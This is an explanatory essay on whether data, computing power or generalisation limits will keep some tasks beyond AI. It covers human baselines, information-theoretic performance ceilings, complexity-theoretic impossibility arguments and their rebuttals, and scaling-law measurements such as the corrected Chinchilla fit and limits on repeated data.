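# Whether some tasks will stay beyond AI: data, computing power and generalisation as limits

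## The claim and how human performance is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks that people use thought for, such as playing chess, translating a text or writing other programs. They now do better than any person on some of these tasks and worse than most people on others. Some researchers think certain tasks will stay beyond AI because the data for learning them do not exist, the computing power would cost too much, or the systems fail on problems unlike those they learned from. Others expect more computing power, more data and better methods to bring AI up to human level on all the remaining tasks.

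Present systems provide evidence for both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) but fail at some basic tasks. Its list of things that AI could not yet do, based on evidence from before December 2025, includes running a project of several days alone, doing household work with a robot, and solving mathematical and scientific problems that need new insight. Such lists go out of date quickly, and more recent evidence comes from *AI in math*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI tracks how often mathematicians acknowledge AI in new papers. It reports that 6% of the mathematics preprints of August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Those credits are the mathematicians'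 own judgement, but they fit poorly with the report's entry on problems that need new insight.

### Four meanings of "never"

The sentence "AI will never surpass people at this task" can mean four different things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

In its strongest form, the claim is that no machine of any kind could do a particular task. A single success would refute this, but no number of failures can establish it, so its supporters need a proof or an argument from physics. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) offers a "no-go theorem" from game theory. Much depends on its definition of a "superhuman" machine as one that outperforms a human player in some games and never does worse than that player in any. A machine that beat people at a thousand games and lost at one would not qualify, so the theorem tells us little about whether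 a machine could do any single task.

A weaker claim is that the machine is possible but nobody will ever be able to afford it. Tim Dettmers, a research scientist at the institute Ai2, argues along these lines in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He says that the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do all the mental work people can) has neglected "the physical reality of computation". To refute the claim about cost, someone would have to show that the measured cost per finished task, including failed attempts and human checking, is below what a skilled person charges. A single, very expensive demonstration would not be enough.

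The speaker may instead mean that present methods cannot do the task. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Breaking news* that neural networks have trouble generalising beyond the space around their training examples, that there will never be enough data to cover every outlier, and that the field needs other approaches. He leaves open that those approaches would work. To refute him, a system built with the same methods would have to succeed on problems that clearly lie outside its training data. But "present methods" keep changing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data, while those since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A sceptic can call these new methods and an optimist can call them the same neural networks, so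 the claim is testable only if its author says in advance which methods it covers.

Finally, the claim may carry a date, such as that AI will not do a task by 2030. A success by then refutes the claim. If there is none, the claim was right, but AI may still succeed the year after. Dated claims also need a well-defined event. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 95%, but the question defines parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that exam performance does not even let us predict whether AI will replace professional workers.

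### Which people, with what tools and in how much time

The word "surpass", like "never", is vague. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that "superhuman" may mean better than the average person, the average expert, any individual, or all of humanity together. The chosen group's measured score is the human baseline, and readers need to know how researchers obtained it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a review of claims about language understanding, found that the claims made at the time lacked adequate grounds. It recommended that researchers publish each person's answers so that others could see the best and worst scores.

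Reporting standards have since made this explicit. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if the benchmark states a human score and explains how its makers measured it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, recruitment and pay, the conditions, the statistical uncertainty, and any difference between the human and AI versions of the test.

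In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI's general mental abilities with those of a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They would give the adults the same instructions and tools as the AI, and report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. As a mark of very high ability, they prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample, because one exceptional participant can set the best score and its uncertainty is hard to estimate. This design suits tests of memory or reasoning, but is of little use for research mathematics or surgery, where most of the sample could not begin the task.

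Tools and speed also complicate the comparison. An AI system usually includes a harness, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and attempts. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, though they acknowledge that a better harness makes the same model look more intelligent. They also want speed recorded, because a system that fixes a programming fault in one minute is more valuable than one that takes six hours. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI alone should be compared with a person alone, because people can use AI too. A system could outperform every unaided expert and still offer little advantage over an expert who uses it.

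Whether AI outperforms humans can depend heavily on the human baseline, as a contest that Epoch AI held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (2025) reports that about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams of four or five, had 4.5 hours for 23 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI. The teams competed against OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 5 of the 23.

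| Human baseline | Human score | o4-mini | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight teams | 19% | 22% | AI slightly ahead |
| Best single team | 26% | 22% | AI behind by one problem |
| Problems that at least one team solved | 35% | 22% | AI clearly behind |
| Average team, reweighted to the difficulty of the full benchmark | about 30% | about 37% reweighted, 19% when tested on the full benchmark | Depends on which AI score one uses |

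None of these rows is a definitive measure of human performance. The average understates what skilled people can do, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields. The pooled score overstates it, because it gives people up to eight attempts at a problem and the model one. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one, and Epoch AI thought people would have done substantially better with more time. With 23 problems, a gap of one problem could also easily be due to chance. The author settled on a human baseline of 30–50% for the full benchmark and expected AI to pass it clearly by the end of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed a much newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, as the leader on mathematics benchmarks.

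### The human level and the ceiling

A human baseline measures how well people do a task, but not how far they are from the task's ceiling. The ceiling is the best score any system could reach with the information available (the next section defines it formally). People come much closer to it on some tasks than on others.

People are far worse than AI at chess. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, because players benefit from long, fast calculation, which people do poorly. The gap is now so wide that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it.

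On other tasks, people may already be close to the best possible performance. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, and a faster computer does not help. The error that remains even for a perfect predictor is called the irreducible error. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that it is high in many areas of real life and that people are essentially at the limit there. They name forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people against their own interest as examples. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, predicts that events will prove them wrong about these two tasks. Human scores alone cannot show that people are at the limit. If every expert is right 60% of the time, the highest possible accuracy may be 61% or 95%, and only an independent estimate of that limit, or a system that does better, can tell the two apart.

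In other tasks, people define the right answer, such as when the task is to say how most readers would take an ambiguous remark. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) argues that tests of whether a machine is human-like should use people's actual responses as the answer key. It reports that human participants showed high levels of disagreement with the single "correct" answer on file in a number of common benchmarks. If success means agreeing with the group, then by definition no machine can surpass people as a group. A machine could still surpass an individual, because any one person will sometimes guess wrongly what the others think, but whether machines will do so is an open question.

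### How the systems learn, and where they might run out

Most current systems are neural networks, layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes an error. In pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text or other recorded data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of running time on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model tries tasks and training shifts it towards the attempts that score well. This works most directly on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check reliably and with little effort, such as sums or code with complete tests.

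Computing power also matters after training. Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses while it works on a problem. So-called reasoning systems use a lot of it because they write out intermediate steps and try alternatives before they answer. An agent is a system that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps.

Each part of this process has a possible weak point. Data may be lacking because people have never written down much of what they know at work, and privacy rules keep other records out of reach. New knowledge may require experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy, and no society will let developers run as many of these as they want.

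If each further gain in AI needs several times as much computing power as the last, progress may become too expensive to continue long before it reaches a physical limit.

The remaining possible limit is generalisation, meaning good performance on problems that differ from those seen in training. If Marcus is right that networks are reliable only on problems close to their training examples, more data will widen the range of problems they can handle but will not remove the limit, and they will keep making mistakes in work where new situations keep arising.

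### The argument that the gaps will close

The best-known general case for optimism comes from Sutton (2019), who found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes instead from general methods that use more computation. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go programs followed the same path 20 years later, but also learned from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced methods that relied on hand-designed ones.

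Sutton attributes the pattern to researchers planning their projects as though the supply of computation were fixed, even though its cost has fallen exponentially. Search and learning are the two techniques that keep improving as the supply grows. On this view, a list of things AI cannot do mostly reflects how much computation was available when the list was written.

In *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI*, David Manheim (2024) accepts that any particular measure will hit a limit, since a test has a maximum score and some of its questions are faulty. But developers want useful systems rather than high test scores, and when one method stops working they try another. When the old trend in transistor density broke in the 2010s, for example, computer chips continued to improve in energy use per computation and cost per transistor. Manheim expects AI to keep improving in a similar way if training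 data run out or computing costs rise, and he cites model-generated training data as one alternative already in use.

"Humans aren't magic", he writes, so there is nothing about intelligence that developers could not replicate or improve. If there is a deeper limit, he thinks it would be "shockingly convenient" for it to fall just below or just above the human level. He compares the sceptics' habit of pointing to whatever people still do better with the "god of the gaps", the practice of placing God only in what science has not yet explained.

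### The argument that limits belong to particular tasks

The most serious reply is that nearly all of this history is correct but does not transfer. Sutton's lesson compares two kinds of method. The general method can win without surpassing people, and for speech and vision he claims only that the newer systems perform much better than the older ones. His clearest examples of programs beating people come from board games, where a program can easily play millions of games and each one ends with a clear result. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks within what range of problems the lesson holds.

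Narayanan and Kapoor compare chess with driving. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself in a few hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data for further improvement, but that loop took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. They argue that where knowledge is tacit, each industry, and sometimes each organisation, will have to go through such a loop separately. High exam marks are also limited evidence of professional ability. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which tests recall of legal knowledge far more than the judgement that legal practice needs.

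This also weakens the point about coincidence. It would be odd if one general limit on intelligence sat exactly at the human level, but there are ordinary reasons why AI might not go far beyond people on particular tasks. When outcomes are largely random, anyone competent ends up near the ceiling. Systems that learn from human records could also level off near human performance wherever they cannot practise and check their own results.

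The argument may not show that some tasks will always be beyond AI. Slow feedback, unrecorded knowledge and costly experiments can make progress slow and expensive, but the self-driving loop was slow and still produced working cars. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. Of the obstacles they describe, only irreducible error would limit every possible machine, and it would limit people too.

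## What mathematical proofs show about limits

For simple tasks, anyone can calculate the irreducible error. Theorems also cover what a system can learn from data, what a neural network can compute in a single pass, and whether it can avoid false statements. When comparing AI with people, it matters whether a theorem applies to both. If it does, it rules out perfection for both, but a machine may still do better than the best person.

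### The ceiling set by the available information

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a general formula for the performance ceiling on tasks where a system must answer in text. In this formula, X is the input, Y is the correct output, and C is any relevant information missing from the input.

The formula measures uncertainty in bits. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone has seen the input, which is 1 bit for two equally likely answers. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the input is known. The difference between them, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the amount of information the input gives about the answer. The ceiling is the share of the original uncertainty that the input removes:

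R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

If R* is 1, the input settles the answer completely. If it is 0, the input is useless.

The proof that no system can exceed R* rests on a standard theorem, the data processing inequality. A model turns the input X into an internal representation T, and then T into its output Ŷ. Each stage receives only what the previous stage passed on, so information about the right answer Y can be lost but cannot increase: I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose two patients have identical test results but different diseases. A system that sees only the results receives the same input both times, so it cannot tell the patients apart, however large it is and however long it computes. It could add a random guess, but the guess would have no connection with the disease. More computing power helps only when the information is already in the input but hard to extract.

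Suppose the two diseases are equally common, and the test identifies the right one 80% of the time, whichever disease the patient has. The best strategy is to believe the test, so no system can be right more than 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, which makes R* about 0.28. R* differs from accuracy because it measures the reduction in uncertainty. Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time but remove no uncertainty. The table adds two more sources of information to the example.

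| Information available | Remaining uncertainty | R* | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 0 | 50% |
| Test result | 0.72 bits | 0.28 | 80% |
| Test result and medical history, which together are right 95% of the time | 0.29 bits | 0.71 | 95% |
| A conclusive second test | 0 bits | 1 | 100% |

A doctor who knows the patient's history can reach 95% accuracy, while a machine that receives only the test result cannot get past 80%. A larger model would not narrow this gap, but giving the machine the history would remove it.

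Majumdar splits the distance to perfection, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from existing information that someone could supply, such as a company's code, a customer's preferences or a fact in a database. The subjective gap comes from information that has no fixed value, because the right output depends on the reader or the cultural moment. Extra context never lowers the ceiling R*, and can raise it by at most the resolvable gap. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have neither gap. Enough context would close the gap in medical diagnosis and factual questions, but creative writing and open-ended advice will always have a subjective gap.

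People cannot close the subjective gap either, since there is nothing for them to know. They can often narrow the resolvable gap, because they have context that machines lack, such as what was said at yesterday's meeting or what the client dislikes. This can keep a machine behind for as long as nobody records the information or passes it on. But the advantage comes from access to information, and sometimes the machine has more of it, for example when it has read a patient's whole file and the doctor has not. Facts that a model memorised in training must also count as part of its input, or the formula puts the ceiling too low.

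Locating the ceiling on a real task is much harder. Majumdar looked for signs of it in benchmark results for code, mathematics, question answering and writing, and treated a benchmark as saturated when the five best models had nearly the same score. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of them were highly saturated. The mathematics benchmarks that were highly saturated had near-perfect top scores. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Models trained in similar ways could get stuck at the same point for reasons unrelated to the ceiling, and a judge who never gives full marks would produce the same pattern. Majumdar acknowledges that R* is not directly observable.

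Another result shows how a small error rate can make long answers unreliable. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If each token has at least a probability ε of introducing an unacceptable error, the chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most e^(−εL). With an error rate of one in a thousand, that limit is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. But this assumes that later text cannot repair an earlier mistake. That assumption does not hold for a model that corrects its mistakes, or runs its program and fixes what fails. Majumdar also proves that a checker which corrects the text along the way limits the damage early errors do later.

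### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much bolder claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. When n is 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰, which no computer could finish.

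The proof makes assumptions that favour the engineers. It assumes that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that reproduces it must exist. A hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw as many samples as she likes of situations paired with the behaviour people show in them. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The finished program A only has to fit into a given amount of memory.

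They also set the standard for success very low. In a situation s, people might show any behaviour from a set B_s, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. The program has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the description of the situation. If people might do 2 out of 10 possible things, a random choice is human-like 20% of the time, and the program must do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some power of 1/n. Even this has to work only with a small probability each time Dr. Ingenia tries.

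The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that a fast solution to this problem would also solve another one that is known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given the widely held but unproven assumption that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The argument then goes as follows:

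1. Suppose that an efficient method for learning human behaviour exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its samples to the method, as if they were situations and human behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat the whole procedure many times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

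All these steps are fast, so together they would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. The learning method therefore cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that systems trained on human data must go wrong in exponentially many situations, that claims that AGI will inevitably arrive are false, and that whatever engineers build in the near future will be a "decoy". They add that engineers cannot avoid this problem by building the mind in parts, because combining the parts would then be intractable.

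### Whether the proof covers real data

The main published objection is in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), which later appeared in the same journal as the proof. In the proof, the learning method receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Nobody has shown that human behaviour contains such patterns. Human behaviour is far more structured, since a chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on these artificial samples, in which case the proof would not reach its contradiction. The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn every pattern of this kind, but Guerzhoy notes that theorists already knew this.

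Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out tasks that AI can already do. The mathematics stays the same if one replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they depict. The proof would then imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. It would also imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

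Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because actual engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia, the imagined engineer in their proof. Guerzhoy replies that the proof makes her task easier in some ways but also harder, because she has to cope with any pattern at all. On this view, the proof gives no bound on the difficulty of learning from human data.

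The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or of people, because its results mainly concern deterministic, fully general solutions. The point about generality applies here, but the one about determinism does not, since the proof also covers methods that use randomness and barely beat chance. Practical experience also suggests that hardness in the worst case need not prevent useful work. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that people expected if easily checked problems turned out to be easy to solve, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

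Finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable might repair the proof. People could, for example, carry out a cryptographic procedure designed so that nobody can work back from its output. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help much. People's working memory is too small for most such procedures, so they use pen and paper, and learning may become easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, prediction is impossible, but then the problem is uninteresting. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, so that question remains open.

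Children pose a problem for the broad reading of the proof. They learn to behave like the people around them from far less data than Dr. Ingenia has, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is computation. If no computational process could learn human-like behaviour from examples, children could not do it either. Defenders of the broad reading could correctly reply that evolution has prepared children's brains for the task, but this means that a good starting point can make the task feasible, and the proof does not show that engineers will never find one.

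Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes the related argument that if no physical process could efficiently produce beings with human-level language, then their evolution on Earth would mean either that the usual assumption about hard problems is false or that something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a weaker reply to van Rooij and colleagues than it looks. Evolution did not have to work from recordings of human behaviour, so the task they describe may be harder than the one evolution solved.

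Even a repaired proof would be about imitating people, not outperforming them. AlphaZero surpassed people at chess without having to play like them. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves distinguish chess, with its fixed board and rules, from the open-ended range of situations that people deal with. Their theorem would not rule out machines surpassing people at one task after another without resembling them.

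### Why every learner needs assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems show why the starting point matters so much. As Guerzhoy summarises them, no model is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, although a good model exists for any particular computable one. For example, a hidden rule might assign "yes" or "no" to each of four objects, and a learner might have seen the labels of three. Two rules fit those three labels, one giving the fourth object "yes" and the other "no". If all rules are equally likely, every learning method will be right about the fourth object half the time.

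Learning therefore works only if some rules are more plausible than others and the learner favours the right ones. This preference is called inductive bias. Convolutional networks, for example, scan every part of a picture for the same small features, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

The theorems apply to brains as much as to computers. People learn successfully because the world has regularities and their brains are suited to many of them, and a machine can benefit from the same regularities. The theorems don't rule out that people's inductive bias suits some tasks better than any bias engineers have found so far, but they give no reason to expect that advantage to last.

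### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some theorems apply to a particular kind of machine. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model has the same number of consecutive steps for an easy problem as for a hard one. This limits them when each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous one, as in tracking where five cups end up after hundreds of swaps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers with realistic numerical precision belong to a class of shallow, highly parallel circuits. If a widely believed conjecture about such circuits is true, no transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for every number of swaps.

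The limit is looser when a model can write out intermediate steps, which reasoning systems rely on. Each token it writes gives it another pass through the network, so it can write down the order of the cups after each swap and use that to work out the next order. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that transformers can in principle solve every problem solvable in polynomial time if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the problem's length.

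Similarly, few people could name the final order of the cups after one glance at a list of two hundred swaps, but almost anyone could work it out with pencil and paper. The one-pass limit still holds back a model that must answer at once, and such a model may do worse than a person who has time to think.

These results are about what a network can represent, but training may still fail to find the right settings for its connections. Guerzhoy (2026) sorts well-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they involve and finds that a surprisingly large number are about learning. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, holds that human-level language needs an internal model of how the world works. Sufficiently large networks can in principle represent such a model, but no theorem has settled whether they can learn one from text.

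### Proofs that some hallucination is unavoidable

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Majumdar cites two proofs that this is inevitable, by Mohsin and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Mohsin and colleagues use an old technique called diagonalisation, which works for any family of models that a computer program could list one after another. In its simplest form, one numbers the models and the questions and defines the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

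The argument is valid, but it has little practical weight. It relies on a set of truths constructed so that the models get them wrong, whereas real facts do not depend on a model's output. Majumdar points out that such proofs show that errors must occur but not how many to expect on a given task, and one error in a trillion answers would be consistent with them. It also matters whether "I don't know" counts as an error. A program that answers only from a list of verified facts and otherwise declines will never state a falsehood, but it will not be very useful.

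If human thinking is computation, the same construction works for people. One can then put every person on the list and invent a question that each of them gets wrong. People also misremember and make things up, and the proofs do not show whether people do so more or less often than machines.

### Arguments that exempt people

A theorem can show that machines will always remain below people only if we assume that the limit it proves does not apply to people. The physicist Roger Penrose argues for this assumption using the incompleteness theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, is strong enough for arithmetic and could be listed by a computer, it leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see the truth of such statements, so their thinking cannot be the work of an ordinary computer. As Guerzhoy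 describes the proposal, human thought may still be computation in some sense, but not of a kind that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could carry out.

If that were true, it would be a barrier for digital machines. But people can be sure that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if they know that the axioms are consistent, and mathematicians have no general method for establishing that. They sometimes trust axioms that later turn out to contradict each other.

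The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument uses a different kind of limit, the intractability of the frame problem in its general form. The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which of one's beliefs a new event should change. Guerzhoy notes that the argument does not claim that people always solve this problem exactly. People get by with good guesses, and the intractability of the exact problem does not stop a machine from doing the same.

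## What scaling measurements show

Theorems don't show how quickly real systems improve as developers use more data and computing power. To measure this, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results. Optimists point out that these formulas have held over enormous ranges of model size and data, while sceptics point out how much more data and computing power each further gain requires.

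### The formula and where it came from

The best-known scaling law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 if the model gave that token a 50% chance and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. If the average loss is L, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens, and e^L is called the perplexity.

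*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) attributes the error term A/N^a to the model having too few parameters and B/D^b to its having too little training text. Together they make up the reducible error. E is what remains when both terms fall to zero, so it is the formula's estimate of the irreducible error. Some error is irreducible because even a perfect predictor cannot know, for example, whether a writer will choose "big" or "large".

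The first widely used version of the formula, published by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), had no E. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The models' loss followed a power law, so each doubling of a resource cut the loss by a fixed percentage, about 5% for parameters. The researchers saw no sign of the trend weakening, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero. They also advised developers to use most of any extra computing power for larger models and much less for more text.

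Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used as much computing power as the older Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the disagreement to the small scale of Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 experiments and to their leaving some parameters out of the count. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found other causes in the details of training and got the 2022 result after correcting for them.

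The 2022 formula contained a mistake of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, and then fitted the formula again. The original fit did not match these points well. Its margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500. One of the lead authors of the 2022 work later explained that the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

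L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law implies an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla. Their original, faulty fit implied about 70.

### What each further gain costs

These exponents imply that to halve the error from having too few parameters, N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.3478), or about 7.3. To halve the error from having too little text, D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.3658), or about 6.7. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the computing power needed is proportional to N times D. Halving both parts of the reducible error therefore takes about 49 times as much computing power.

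The table applies the corrected formula to a model of Chinchilla's size.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| Reducible error halved | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 49 | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| Reducible error halved again | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 2,400 | 1.86 | 6.4 |
| No reducible error | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.82 | 6.2 |

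The first 49-fold increase lowers the total loss by only 4%, because the formula treats most of the starting loss as irreducible. The improvement can still be important, since that 4% could include the difference between a correct and an incorrect proof.

The factor of 49 is uncertain. Each exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, and the exponents from the faulty 2022 fit would give a factor of about 88. The estimate also depends on the training method staying the same and new text always being available.

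### When new text runs out

The standard formula treats every training token as new. If developers run short of text, they can train the model on the same text several times, but repetition gradually stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 in which up to about four passes through the data were almost as good as new text. Gains remained meaningful up to about 16 passes and ended at 40.

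One way to put this into the formula is to replace D with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly extra passes lose value. As R grows, the effective amount of data, D_eff, rises towards an upper limit of U × (1 + R*). Under this formula, a model can learn only a limited amount from a fixed collection of text, however much computing power the developer has.

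Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, object that the standard formula has further faults when data are scarce. It predicts an infinite loss for a model with no data, although a model that has learned nothing can simply guess, and so has a finite loss L₀. It also cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. Their replacement is

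L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

D counts only unique examples, while T counts every example the model sees, including repeats. The last part of h is the overfitting term, which grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of unique data increases. Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most computing power or the most data, fitted several formulas to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the held-out runs. Their own formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. It implies that for any fixed set of data, the best achievable loss gets worse beyond a certain model size, even with unlimited computing power. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also distinguishes cases where computing power, data or model size is the bottleneck.

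Bryant and Liu stress that each fit holds only for one way of training, so the turning point may not be a firm limit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, shows how much the training method matters. The researchers limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computing power. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they increased weight decay, a setting that keeps connection strengths small, to about 30 times its usual value, larger models did steadily better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43.

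Kim and colleagues next trained several models with 300 million parameters each and combined their predictions. The new curve levelled off at 3.34, and at 3.27 after they adjusted the settings for combined models. Just three models together beat 3.43, the best possible result for a single model of any size according to the earlier curve. Combining more and larger models lowered the limit further, and they estimate that the usual method would need about five times as much text to match it.

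The experiment used the same data throughout, so the limits on the first two curves came from the training methods. Chinchilla was trained on about 7,000 times more text, and the prediction that the savings persist at larger scales is itself an extrapolation. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about claiming that a fitted curve shows the most AI can learn from the available text.

### From prediction error to useful work

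A smooth fall in the loss does not show which tasks a model will master. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a valuable skill may affect very few tokens. Suppose one token in a million is a digit that the model can predict reliably only by doing a long calculation. A model that guesses evenly among the ten digits has a loss of 2.30 on that token. If it learns to calculate perfectly, its average loss falls by 0.0000023, too little to notice on a chart.

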